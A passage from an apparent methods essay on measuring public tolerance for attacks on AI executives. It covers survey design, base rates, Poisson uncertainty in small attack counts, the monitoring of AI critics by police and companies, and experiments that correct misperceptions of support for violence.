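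The 2026 paper reports small increases in willingness to use violence alone or in a group, but these seem to come largely from the scoring. The published averages match the data only if people who rejected violence for every objective, and so were never asked about willingness, count as 0 and people who answered "not willing" count as 1. Someone who moved from "never justified" to "sometimes justified, but I wouldn't do it" would therefore be scored as more willing. The share who were very or completely willing to act alone was 3.8 percent in 2024 and 3.7 percent in 2025.

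Wintemute and colleagues write that support for violence and willingness to commit it do not "deterministically indicate" that a respondent will do so, and that people fail to act for many reasons, including being talked out of it. They also maintain that the association between attitude and behavior is well established. Their data could help test whether a willing answer reflects a settled disposition. If the 1.8 percent who were very willing to kill in 2025 were mostly different people from those who said so in 2024, their answers would look more like a passing mood or a survey mistake.

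### Opinion and action as separate paths

Attitudes predict ordinary behavior fairly well. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in a 1995 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.38 between an attitude and later behavior, so attitudes accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in what people did. Attitudes predict behavior better when the two match in act, target, setting and time, a principle that the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein set out in 1977. A question about throwing a firebomb at an executive's house this year should therefore predict that act better than a question about "political violence" would.

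These results don't transfer easily to terrorism, because the studies mostly measure behaviors like voting, which many people do without risking prison. In 2021, Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies of radicalization, treating radical attitudes, intentions and behavior as separate outcomes. They found that most single risk factors had small effects. Much of the research on behavior also relies on self-reports or compares offenders with others after the crime. An offender interviewed in prison may have come to believe in the cause only after he acted, perhaps because believing in it makes the act easier to live with.

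Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study political radicalization, argue that opinion and action need separate models, and they describe each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid runs from people who don't care about the cause, through sympathizers and people who justify violence for the cause, to people who feel a personal moral duty to take part. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high place in one doesn't imply a high place in the other. They say people can also reach violence through a personal grudge, love for someone already involved, or a wish for thrills or status, and adopt the ideology later.

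The theory implies that someone could believe for years that he has a duty to stop AI companies by force and never do more than post about it. It also implies that a bored 19-year-old with no view on AI might help a friend wreck a substation.

Peter Neumann, who studies terrorism at King's College London, objects that separating belief from action goes too far, because beliefs help to explain why someone picks one target and not another. He has a point, since a grudge or a taste for danger doesn't by itself lead anyone to target an AI executive. But beliefs can shape the choice of target and still be little help in predicting who will act, so Neumann and the two psychologists disagree less than they seem to. The Davis surveys fit the two-pyramid model in a limited way, since justification and willingness moved differently, but both were measured by what people said, not what they did.

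### One attacker per 900,000 approvers

Suppose that 1 percent of US adults think it was justified to firebomb an AI executive's home. There are about 270 million adults, so 2.7 million people approve. If three of them carry out attacks in a year, that is

2,700,000 / 3 = 900,000 approvers for each attacker

An approver's chance of attacking that year is then close to an American's yearly chance of being struck by lightning. This estimate errs on the high side because it assumes that every attacker approves of such violence and that a different person carried out each attack.

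A survey is useless for finding attackers. A sample of 2,000 adults would contain 20 approvers and almost certainly no attackers. A pollster would need to interview 90 million adults to expect one attacker among the respondents.

Better questions wouldn't solve the problem. A follow-up test that identified every future attacker and correctly ruled out 99 percent of the other approvers would be far better than any real test of dangerousness. Given to all 2.7 million approvers, it would still flag about 27,000 harmless people along with the three attackers. Asking people whether they are willing to kill has the same problem. The 1.8 percent of respondents who told the Davis team that they were very or completely willing to kill would correspond to almost 5 million adults. The United States has roughly 20,000 homicides a year for all reasons combined, so more than 99 percent of those 5 million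 kill nobody in a given year.

Approval may still be relevant to attacks. If all three attackers came from the 2.7 million approvers and none from the other 267 million adults, approval would be a necessary condition for attacking, but the correlation between the two would be only about 0.001 because almost all approvers do nothing. If approval doubled and attacks doubled with it, the rise would matter a great deal, even though nobody could identify the six attackers in advance. It is unknown whether attacks would double, since new approvers may hold milder views than existing ones.

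### How approval could matter without new attackers

People who would never hurt anyone can still help someone who has. The evidence for this is uneven.

Donations are the best documented route. By May 2025, donors had given more than $1 million online to the legal defense of Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing Brian Thompson. If the average gift was $25, that took about 40,000 gifts, or one for every 6,750 US adults, so a tiny minority can fund a large legal defense. But a donor may believe that Mangione is innocent or that everyone deserves a good lawyer. And a fund set up after a killing doesn't show that the killer expected one.

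Jurors are a more worrying possibility on paper. Criminal convictions in the United States require a unanimous jury, so one stubborn juror can block a verdict. If 1 percent of adults approve of an attack, the chance that 12 randomly chosen jurors include at least one approver is

1 − 0.99¹² = 11 percent

If 1 percent of people approve of an attack, a randomly chosen 12-person jury has an 11 percent chance of including at least one approver. At 4 percent approval, the chance is 39 percent. Several things reduce the risk that an approver lets a defendant go free. Lawyers question jurors and remove those who seem biased, a deadlocked jury usually leads to a new trial, and someone who approves of an act may still vote to convict. In the murder experiments by Westwood and colleagues, nearly all attentive respondents wanted criminal charges. If only 1 in 20 approvers would refuse to convict, the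 chance of having such a juror at 1 percent approval is about 0.6 percent.

Some evidence links public attitudes to witnesses' silence, but it comes from wars. Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro found that Iraqi civilians gave coalition forces fewer tips after those forces had killed civilians, and more after insurgents had. In an American city, an attacker would need nearly everybody to keep quiet. The search for Thompson's killer ended when an employee at a McDonald's in Pennsylvania called the police. Even if one person in ten would protect an attacker, the chance that five strangers who recognize him would all stay silent is one in 100,000. This estimate doesn't apply to his friends, who are likely to share his views and to know about the attack before it happens.

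There is good evidence for imitation. Robert Holden, who studied aircraft hijackings around 1970, found that successful ones in the United States led to further attempts. But imitation doesn't require public approval, because a would-be hijacker could learn from the news that the method worked even if everyone else watching was horrified.

Public approval ought to matter most as encouragement, since people may do what they think others will admire. Wintemute and colleagues cite research showing that violent rhetoric from political leaders increases support for violence among their followers. Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin came closer to measuring behavior in an experiment before the 2016 election. Telling some people that Trump was certain to win their state made them more willing to let others know that they had authorized a donation to an anti-immigration group. So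 beliefs about what others accept can change what people do openly, but the experiment involved a lawful donation, which is very different from arson.

If potential attackers care what others think, friends and relatives can also dissuade them. Wintemute and colleagues say that many people who say they are willing to use violence are open to persuasion, and they want the large majority who reject violence to say so publicly. This would take little effort, but their surveys don't test whether it prevents attacks.

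### Measures closer to behavior

Survey respondents can call violence "justified" without giving anything up. Researchers can learn more by offering them a real choice with a small cost, as Bursztyn and his coauthors did with donations.

For AI, a survey could give each respondent a dollar to keep or donate. The recipients might be a lawful campaign for AI regulation, a fund that protects threatened local officials, the legal defense of someone accused of attacking an AI executive, and, for comparison, the legal defense of someone accused of an ordinary arson. If 5 percent give to the defendant in the AI case and 4 percent to the accused arsonist, most of these donors probably care about fair trials. If the figures are 5 percent and 0.5 percent, donors are responding to the AI target. The researcher would have to make the donations as promised, so an ethics board must first agree that funding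 legal aid is acceptable. No money should go to a group that justifies or plans violence.

A survey can similarly end with a link to a genuine petition, and the researcher records who signs. Wording matters as much here as in a poll question, because a petition to "drop the charges" also attracts people who think the accused man is ill. Signing a petition that calls on AI's critics to condemn the attack is decent evidence of disapproval, but not signing could mean approval, laziness or a dislike of being told what to condemn.

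Donation measures can show whether people who approve of an attack will spend a little money to support the attacker. If 4 percent call an attack justified and hardly any of them will give a dollar on the attacker's behalf, approval seems to do little to help attackers financially. Donations don't reveal who will attack, because giving a dollar to a defense fund is much closer to voting than to throwing a firebomb, and the same base rate of violence applies to donors as to approvers. They also don't remove careless answers. Someone who clicks at random will donate at random, so respondents should have to type the amount and the recipient's name.

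### Counting threats and attacks

To learn whether violence against AI targets is growing, researchers have to count incidents. The records come from police, prosecutors, journalists and the companies' own security teams, and each source depends on someone deciding to report an incident.

*Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), published by the little-known local outlet The San Francisco Focal, counts at least nine police reports that Anthropic filed during the year over threats to its staff and offices. Five of the nine threats came from conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and the company's security staff doubted that some of them were credible. A company that doesn't check its users' conversations for threats would have filed only four reports in the same circumstances. If a company started checking halfway through the year, its count could double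 with no change in public hostility.

Police attention changes too. An intelligence bulletin about attacks on data centers makes officers more likely to record a cut fence as sabotage when they would previously have blamed copper thieves. The industry's lobbying could have a larger effect. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI industry groups have spent months asking for AI to be designated critical infrastructure, the category that covers dams and nuclear plants. Companies and federal agencies could then share more information about individuals, so more incidents would be recorded. Incidents can also be undercounted, since a county commissioner may delete an ugly voicemail and a company may hide a threat to avoid frightening staff or investors.

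Even with complete records, the total depends on the inclusion rule. These six incidents from 2026 could all appear in a list of threats and attacks connected with AI:

| Incident | Violence | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shots at Councilman Gibson's house | Yes | The note at the door suggests one |
| Firebomb at Altman's home | Yes | A document the accused man allegedly wrote |
| Attack on the doors of OpenAI's headquarters, same morning | Damage and a threat to kill | Same suspect |
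| Gunfire near Altman's home, two arrests | Yes | OpenAI says it had nothing to do with Altman |
| Man in Anthropic's lobby | No | He said an executive was "going to be killed" |
| Man who told Claude he had the company's chief executive "in his sights" | No | He told a newspaper he was joking |

A strict count of violent acts with an apparent link to AI gives two incidents, or three if the attack on the headquarters counts separately. A broad count gives six. How an incident is classified can depend on a detail, as in the lobby incident. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*, the man followed an employee through the door on 15 April and showed a guard an envelope with the executive's name on it, but said he needed to warn someone. That could be a threat, a delusion or a sincere warning.

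Existing databases also differ in which incidents they count. The Global Terrorism Database requires intentional violence, or an immediate threat of it, by someone other than a state. Its other criteria include a political, economic, religious or social goal and an intention to send a message to a wider audience. The firebombing would probably qualify if the allegations are true, but the remark to Claude would not. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University tracks threats and harassment against local officials, so it could cover Gibson but not Altman.

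It is safest to count attacks and threats separately. Police learn of shootings and fires whether or not anyone is monitoring AI's critics, so those counts are fairly comparable from year to year. The number of recorded threats depends far more on monitoring, so the threat series should note whenever a company or police force changes how it looks for them. It also helps to record the number of potential targets, because if data centers and attacks on them both double, the risk to each data center stays the same.

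A researcher can estimate the total number of incidents, including unrecorded ones, by comparing two lists made independently. If journalists record 10 incidents, police record 12, and 6 appear on both lists, then the journalists recorded half of those known to police. If they also recorded half of all incidents, the total is 20 (10 × 12 / 6). The method underestimates the total when one list draws on the other, as when reporters get their stories from police.

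### What three attacks can show

Small counts vary a lot by luck. Suppose attacks happen independently and at a steady underlying rate. The number in a year then follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of k events when the average is λ:

chance of k events = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

Three attacks in a year are compatible with a true yearly average, λ, of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. Outside that range, three would be a very surprising result, because there is only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing three or more attacks when the average is about 0.6, and the same chance of seeing three or fewer when it is about 8.8. The figure of 900,000 approvers per attacker could therefore be anything from about 300,000 to more than 4 million.

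Changes from one year to the next are just as hard to interpret. A rise from three attacks this year to six next year could easily be chance, though newspapers will report that attacks have doubled. If nine attacks fall at random across two equally dangerous years, the split is at least that uneven about half the time. After a year with three attacks, the next year's count would have to reach 12 before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5 percent standard.

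Real attacks aren't fully independent either, because one person may attack twice in a morning and one attack may inspire another. The counts therefore vary more than the formula implies, so the range of 0.6 to 8.8 is, if anything, too narrow. A small count is still a good reason to protect people, but a security chief can't use it to judge whether the danger is growing.

### When protest becomes a warning sign

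Police and companies can't wait for statistical certainty, so they look for warning signs of an attack. Civil libertarians object that the signs they choose often fit lawful critics.

For *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a December 2025 bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. Fusion centers were set up across the country after the attacks of September 2001 to share intelligence between local, state and federal police. The bulletin warned that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centers, though the center admitted that it had no specific information about any plan in the area. The bulletin treated "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest that the Constitution may well protect, as an indicator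 of risk. Its examples included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centers, but also a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*.

In the center's defense, police can hardly hold back every warning until they have a named suspect and a date. Four months after the bulletin, someone did shoot at Councilman Gibson's house, but that was in Indianapolis, and nothing so far suggests that monitoring memes or protests would have led anyone to the shooter. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that these were "legitimate, popular political concerns". Because the concerns are popular, expressing them is a poor indicator of violence. If a million people protest against data centers and three of them turn violent, a system that flags protesters is wrong 999,997 times. Pennsylvania's governor apologized for similar monitoring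 in 2010, after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

Companies watch activists as well. In September, Boguslaw used job postings and a podcast interview with security managers to describe monitoring at Anthropic. In one case, a contractor alerted the company that a protest had been moved to an earlier time, which let it take an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. A job posting for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. The company also tracks individuals through what it calls a person-of-interest process. Anthropic didn't answer Boguslaw's questions, but it had told The Wall Street Journal that tracking people over time allows it "to catch escalation patterns early". According to the newspaper, several people involved in incidents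 reported to police were already being tracked.

That reply is the best argument for monitoring, but it leaves out how many people the company was following. If 5 of 20 people went on to make threats, the process works remarkably well, but if it was 5 of 2,000, the company is mostly collecting files on harmless people. The result is also partly circular, because a security team is more likely to notice and report an incident when it is already watching the person.

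The headline of Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) is stronger than the evidence in Boguslaw's article supports. Rerouting a car around a protest requires knowing only when and where the protest is, and doesn't infringe anyone's right to hold it. The one police report the article describes in detail concerned the man who told Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had the chief executive in his sights. He named a victim and a weapon, so his statement is quite unlike a meme, even if he was joking. Anthropic's handling of it still deserves criticism. Boguslaw reports that the company refused to show police the messages, which left officers with a named suspect and no way to judge what he had written. A company also has a reason to report too much, since it will face terrible publicity if it ignores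 a man who later kills someone, but little consequence for a false alarm.

The debate over designating AI as critical infrastructure is similar. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the designation, argues that almost every other vital sector now depends on AI, so its failure or destruction could do enormous damage. Boguslaw's sources reply that the main effect would be more surveillance of AI's critics. Both could be right, because the designation could bring separate powers to protect buildings from sabotage and to collect information about their opponents.

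A reasonable rule is to act on specific statements and conduct, such as a named victim, a weapon or repeated visits to someone's home, and to keep no records on people merely for attending a protest or hating a company. Police and companies could also publish how many people they track, how many they report and how many of those courts convict. Those numbers would help outsiders judge whether the monitoring works, and help researchers who use the same records to count threats. Threat counts will still be hard to interpret once people know that someone may be reading, because a drop in threats made to chatbots might only mean that angry users have become more careful about what they type.

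## Running a study and reporting the result

A university or polling firm could measure tolerance for attacks on AI executives by surveying about 5,400 people every six months and keeping a shorter survey ready in case of another attack. That is expensive but feasible. PRRI's survey on political violence was slightly larger.

### The full design

Before the first interview, the researchers publish a dated plan that they can't quietly change later. It lists the quantities they will estimate, the exact questions, the answers that count as approval, the attention checks, the highest plausible support among people who fail those checks, and the subgroups they will report. Otherwise a team that gets 3 percent under one counting rule and 23 percent under another can report whichever figure makes the better story.

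A study should have one main target quantity. For the first wave, it could be the percentage of adults living in the United States in the first half of March 2027 who say it would be morally justified to throw a firebomb at the home of an AI company's head, while people are asleep inside, because the attacker believes the company is harming people. The researchers should report separate figures for tolerance of sabotage, killing and the real attack of April 2026. They should leave out willingness to take part in violence, because detecting a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent would take about 4,700 people per wave even without weighting, and a few careless answers would ruin the estimate.

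The respondents come from a probability panel. They first complete three attention checks of different kinds, all on neutral material, and a few trap questions. Then they answer the draft questions about AI targets.

| Part of the survey | People | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Firebombing question, AI executive as victim | 2,700 | The main estimate |
| Same question with a health insurer, a supermarket chain or a private quarrel | 900 each | Comparison items |
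| Severity ladder | All 5,400 | Separates sabotage from killing |
| Stronger promise of anonymity | A random half | Tests for concealment |
| Follow-up interviews | About 240 | Shows what people meant |

The supermarket version matters because the choice of victim can make violence seem more or less justified. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a US experiment on political violence, people found violence more justified against a member of the other party, and less justified against a member of their own, than against a victim whose party wasn't named. Without a fairly neutral victim for comparison, a researcher can't tell whether a difference between two targets comes from dislike of one or protectiveness toward the other.

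If 15 percent of the 2,700 fail the checks and 3 percent of the rest approve, there will be about 69 attentive approvers. A human interviewer calls all of them within a week and asks what they were picturing when they answered. Kennedy reinterpreted only the answers that sounded violent, so the interviewer also calls 70 randomly chosen attentive people who didn't approve. Seventy calls are enough to reveal a common misunderstanding but too few to correct the estimate. Each person called represents about 32 people who didn't approve, so finding just one who does approve would suggest that the survey had missed about 32 approvers, nearly half as many as it found.

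The last 100 interviews are with people who failed the checks. If 10 of them approve when asked again, the true share in that group is unlikely to be above 18 percent, which gives some support for a cap of 20 percent. This assumes that people who answer the phone resemble those who don't.

In each later wave, researchers invite half of the previous respondents back and add new ones. They can then see whether approval lasts among the returning respondents, and compare them with the new ones to see whether having answered before changes people's answers. Most people on a good panel come back. In 2025, 89.9 percent of the people Wintemute and colleagues invited completed the survey.

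### How many people a wave needs

Suppose approval rises from one wave to the next, from a share p₁ to a share p₂. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent standard, each wave needs

people per wave = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent standard and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. For a rise from 3 to 5 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 people.

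| Real change | People per wave, before weighting |
|---|---|
| 3% to 6% | 750 |
| 3% to 5% | 1,500 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 3% to 4% | 5,300 |

Weighting raises these numbers because counting some answers more than others makes the estimates less precise. If weighting raises the variance by half, which is not an extreme assumption, 1,500 becomes 2,250. Allowing for the 15 percent of respondents who fail the checks raises that to about 2,650, which the design rounds up to 2,700. The groups of 900 are large enough to distinguish 3 percent approval of violence against the AI victim from 1 percent for the supermarket victim, but not from 2 percent.

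The answers of inattentive people remain uncertain however large the sample is. If 3 percent of attentive respondents approve, 15 percent of the sample is inattentive, and at most 20 percent of those people approve, the bounds are

lowest = 0.85 × 3% = 2.55%

highest = 2.55% + 0.15 × 20% = 5.55%

So the population share lies between about 2.6 and 5.6 percent before sampling error, and between roughly 1.8 and 6.3 percent after it. Suppose approval among attentive people then rises to 5 percent. The new bounds are 4.3 and 7.3 percent, which overlap with the old ones even though the survey was large enough to detect the rise. The researchers can report that approval rose among attentive respondents, but to extend this to all adults they have to assume that inattentive people's views didn't move the other way. If only 5 percent of the sample were inattentive, the bounds would be 2.9 to 3.9 percent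 before the rise and 4.8 to 5.8 percent after it, and would not overlap. Spending money on reducing inattention may therefore help more than spending it on a larger sample.

### The days after an attack

An attack can change opinion quickly, but the direction has varied in previous cases. When a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, a daily national survey was already running. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2024), in *The July 2024 Trump assassination attempt was followed by lower in-group support*, compared 3,572 people who answered it in the 26 days before the attempt with 703 who answered in the four days after. Republicans' support for murdering a Democrat fell by just under 2 points, to about zero, and Democrats' attitudes didn't change.

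That is reassuring, but the numbers are small. If about 280 of the 703 were Republicans, 2 percent of them is five or six people. Holliday and colleagues also compared 637 other periods and reported no difference nearly as large. This is odd, because samples of this size should vary more than that by chance. Among the 345 people they had also interviewed before the attempt, five supported murder beforehand and four afterwards, which is too few to tell whether support changed.

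A Dutch study had a different result. In October 2023 someone attacked Thierry Baudet, the leader of a far-right party, and gave him a minor concussion. Nai, Van Erkel and Bos (2025), in *Violence Against Politicians Drives Support for Political Violence Among (Some) Voters*, were running a survey that invited a new random batch of people every other day, so the people who answered before and after the attack should have been similar. They predicted that support for violence would fall in general but rise among the party's own voters and among people who disliked the party and took pleasure in its misfortunes. Support rose slightly in the latter group, but they found no rise among the party's voters. The batches averaged about 190 people, which was workable for their broad measure of support. For an attitude that 3 percent of people hold, a batch that size would include about six people who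 hold it.

The closest precedent for an attack on an AI executive is the killing of Brian Thompson. Vargiu and Nai, in *Partisan Differences in Support for Political Violence*, had a similar survey running in the United States at the time. *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that respondents read about an invented man who beats a political opponent with a baseball bat, and rated their support for him. Democrats became slightly less supportive after the killing on 4 December 2024, then more supportive after the arrest on 9 December, when people online were calling Mangione a folk hero. The researchers think this folk hero story caused the rise, but they couldn't tell which respondents had come across it. The survey ended on 17 December, so it can't show whether the rise lasted.

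These cases suggest that an attack reduces support for violence among people who side with the victim and may increase it among people who dislike the victim. Most Americans distrust AI companies, so the Trump case is probably a poor guide to how they would react to an attack on one. The cases also suggest that one survey right after an attack isn't enough. A pollster who stopped on 8 December would have missed the rise among Democrats.

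The researchers should therefore send the short wave to the 5,400 people from the last full wave, because their feelings about AI companies were recorded before the attack, which may have changed them. A random half gets the invitation within two days of the attack and the other half three weeks later. Everyone answers the AI version of the firebombing question, three items from the ladder and one question about the new attack, which takes about four minutes. If 60 percent of each half reply in time, the researchers can detect a rise from 3 percent to about 5.5 percent or a fall to about 1.4 percent.

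The published plan has to define what triggers the short survey wave, or the team will be tempted to wait for an attack that suits its theory. A workable trigger is any physical attack on a person or an occupied building that police or the attacker link to AI. An ethics board should approve the questions in advance, with the place and the damage left blank.

Survey results can be published soon after an attack. Charlie Kirk was killed on 10 September 2025, and Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) appeared on 23 September. It reported that at least 93 percent of each partisan group saw political violence as a major problem. The lab could publish quickly because it had been asking the same questions for years.

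### Very liberal adults under 30

Journalists will want to know who the approvers are, and will be especially interested in young people on the far left. Suppose 3 percent of adults are both very liberal and under 30. About 69 of the roughly 2,300 attentive people who got the AI version would be in that group. If five of them approved instead of two, the group's approval rate would be 7 percent instead of 3, and three bogus respondents who lied about their age could produce that difference. At 7 percent, the group would look more than twice as tolerant as the country, although its true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percent.

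To detect a rise from 3 to 5 percent within this group, the researchers would need 1,500 of its members in each wave:

1,500 / 0.03 = 50,000 attentive adults

Showing that 5 percent of the group approves, compared with 3 percent of everyone else, is somewhat easier but still takes about 32,000 interviews. Both figures are before weighting. Even the survey that Holliday and colleagues used, with 104,123 interviews over almost two years, would contain only about 3,100 members of such a group. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society, and support for* draws on a survey of thousands, but notes that its breakdowns often leave fewer than 100 people giving a particular response.

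A panel company that already knows its members' ages and politics can invite more people from the age and political group being studied. This works if the panel is large enough, but a panel of 60,000 would have only about 1,800 members in that group, and not all of them would answer. The researchers could also combine several survey waves, which gives a better estimate of the group's tolerance for violence but can't show whether it changed between those waves.

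If a team compares 20 groups that don't really differ from the rest of the country, the chance that at least one difference looks significant is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). The plan should therefore name two or three groups in advance. Groups defined by broad categories of age and of trust in AI companies would be sensible choices.

### A cheaper version

A team with little money should run fewer waves and ask fewer questions before it gives up random recruitment. It could buy space on a shared survey, in which a polling firm puts several clients' questions to the same 1,000 members of a probability panel. Five questions would be enough: lawful protest, sabotage of an empty building site, the firebombing, a killing, and the firebombing again with the head of a supermarket chain as the victim. The team would also need at least one trap question and one attention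 check.

This version estimates the level of approval nearly as well as the full design. If 3 percent of attentive people approve, the range including sampling error is about 1.4 to 6.7 percent, compared with 1.8 to 6.3 percent in the full design. Surveying more people narrows the range only a little because most of the uncertainty comes from inattentive respondents.

The cheap version is much worse at everything else. Two such surveys could detect a rise in approval from 3 percent only if it reached about 6.5 percent. Everyone answers both the AI and the supermarket question, so some people will repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which hides real differences. Without follow-up interviews, the team can't learn what the approvers were picturing or whether the 20 percent cap is reasonable. It also learns nothing about concealment or the days after an attack.

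An opt-in panel is even cheaper, and its results are more useful when they are low. Careless and bogus answers mostly inflate estimates of a rare attitude, so if an opt-in poll with good trap questions shows 2 percent approval, the true share is probably not much higher, unless many people hide their approval or AI programs are answering for them. A high figure, such as 15 percent, may only mean that the screening failed. It is a reason to pay for a better survey, and the team shouldn't announce it as a finding about the country.

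### Surveys, posts and attacks side by side

Surveys, online posts and attacks measure different things in different units, and somebody will want to combine them into a single index of hostility to AI. Here are invented results for two half-years:

| | First half | Second half | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive adults who call the firebombing justified | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Approving posts per 1,000 randomly sampled posts about attacks | 40 | 90 | +125% |
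| Attacks on AI targets | 3 | 4 | +33% |

The share of people who approve hasn't changed, and one extra attack could easily be chance. But the average of the three changes is 53 percent, so an analyst could announce that support for violence against AI had risen by half. If a few people posted a great deal, the number of approving accounts might have risen by only 25 percent, and an index that counted accounts instead of posts would have risen by 19 percent. There is no correct way to weight a percentage of adults against a number of attacks.

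The three rows are better left separate and read together. Findings about general dislike of AI, such as the ABC News finding that most Americans call it bad for society, don't belong in any of them.

| Survey | Posts | Attacks | Most likely meaning | Check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Tolerance and danger may both have grown | Whether one famous attack drove all three |
| Flat | Up | Flat | The same approvers are louder, or more visible | Number of accounts, changes in ranking and moderation |
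| Flat | Up | Up | A few people are becoming more dangerous without wider support | Links between the posters and the attackers |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Approval has spread quietly, or the survey has a fault | Comparison items, panel, share who failed the checks |
| Down | Up | Flat | Most people recoil from a recent attack while sympathizers celebrate | A second survey some weeks later |
| Flat | Flat | Up | Chance, better recording, or attackers who need no audience | Reporting rules, and the next year's count |

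The rows aren't independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. One spectacular attack adds to the count, is widely discussed on social media for weeks and may change what people tell pollsters. Three separate attacks in different months, followed by a lasting rise in approval, would be more convincing than a simultaneous jump in every row.

When the rows conflict, readers should use each one only for what it measures. A security team that sees more attacks should protect people even if the survey shows no change, since a few attackers can be dangerous without public support. A journalist writing about public opinion should rely on the survey, even when the posts are horrifying. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, there were no survey results, and many commentators judged public opinion from the posts instead.

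### What people think others approve of

Careful reporting also matters because people already overestimate how many others support violence. In *Democrats overestimate Republicans’ support for political violence more than vice versa*, Democrats guessed that 29.6 percent of Republicans support political violence, when 1.8 percent of Republicans said they did. Republicans guessed 19.5 percent for Democrats, when 3.5 percent of Democrats said they did. Some of this may be a general difficulty with small numbers, since people also greatly overestimate how many Reddit accounts post severely toxic comments. According to More in Common's *Attitudes towards political violence in the United States*, evidence from the 2020 election to the 2024 attempt on Trump's life consistently shows both parties making this mistake.

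Such a perceived norm might affect what people themselves approve of. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) asked Democrats and Republicans to estimate the other side's support for violence and willingness to take part in it. The estimates were 245 to 442 percent too high, or roughly three and a half to five and a half times the real level. The researchers then showed a random half of the participants the true figures next to their guesses. Those participants reported less support for violence than people who saw no correction, and in one experiment they were still less willing to engage in it a month later. The effect was largest among people whose guesses had been furthest off.

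Later tests have been less encouraging. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, repeated the experiment but also showed some people a challenge to the correction, which they would probably see in real life. The working paper, *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (2022), reports the results for 1,384 partisans. The scores are averages on a 0-to-100 scale, so a score of 15 does not mean that 15 percent of people support violence.

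| What people saw | Their own support for violence |
|---|---|
| No correction | 14.86 |
| The other side's real answers | 8.95 |
| The real answers, and a reminder that polls can be badly wrong | 14.53 |
| The real answers, and a less flattering poll about the other side | 12.84 |

The correction alone cut support by 40 percent. A short paragraph about the poor performance of election polls wiped out nearly the whole effect.

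Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, are even more skeptical. In a panel of 9,810 people, beliefs about the other party varied so much over time that, for many people, the effect of a correction would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation within a month. The evidence from 67 earlier statistical tests was weak, and in new experiments with 2,846 people, corrections had no consistent effect on support for violence. But those experiments don't directly refute Mernyk and colleagues, because they corrected beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices, and didn't tell people how few of their opponents support violence.

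*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports that effect among 534 state legislators. It is fair to conclude that telling people the truth about their opponents sometimes lowers their own support for violence, though the effect is modest and easily undone. Morris (2025) overstates this in the subheading of *Why most polls overstate support for political violence*, where he writes that misperceptions increase public support for violence.

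Nobody seems to have tried a correction with AI, and the usual explanation for the effect doesn't fit AI well. Mernyk and colleagues studied two parties that fear each other, and a person who expects the other side to attack may approve of striking first. AI's critics don't expect executives to attack them. They are more likely to be influenced by what other critics think, because someone who believes that half the movement would cheer an attack may feel that he is acting on its behalf. The most relevant evidence is therefore a pilot experiment by You and Lee, summarized in *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, in which correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much one's own side hates the other reduced support for partisan violence. One pilot is weak evidence, but the idea would be easy to test. The full survey could ask people how many out of 100 critics of AI companies would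 call the firebombing justified, then show a random half of them the real figure before asking about their own view. That last question should come at the end of the survey, so that the correction can't affect the main estimate.

How researchers display the figure may also matter. Markant and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, randomly divided 483 people into four groups. One group saw no data about the other party. The other three saw its members' answers as an average alone, an average with a bar covering the middle 75 percent, or an average with a dot for every answer. Standard tests showed no significant effect on support for violence. In a more sensitive model, the dots lowered support by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with seeing no data, the average alone by 2.6 and the bar by 1.3. The corrections mainly reduced support among people who had expressed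 some, and didn't increase the number who rejected violence completely. People whose guesses about the other party had been furthest off trusted the data least. For an attitude held by 3 percent of people, a picture of 100 dots with three colored in is accurate and easy to understand, whether or not it changes opinions.

### Two headlines from the same data

Suppose the second full wave, in September 2027, gives these answers to the question about firebombing an AI executive's home:

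| Answer | Passed the checks | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely justified | 1% | 2% |
| Probably justified | 2% | 3% |
| Probably not justified | 9% | 11% |
| Definitely not justified | 82% | 77% |
| Don't know | 6% | 7% |

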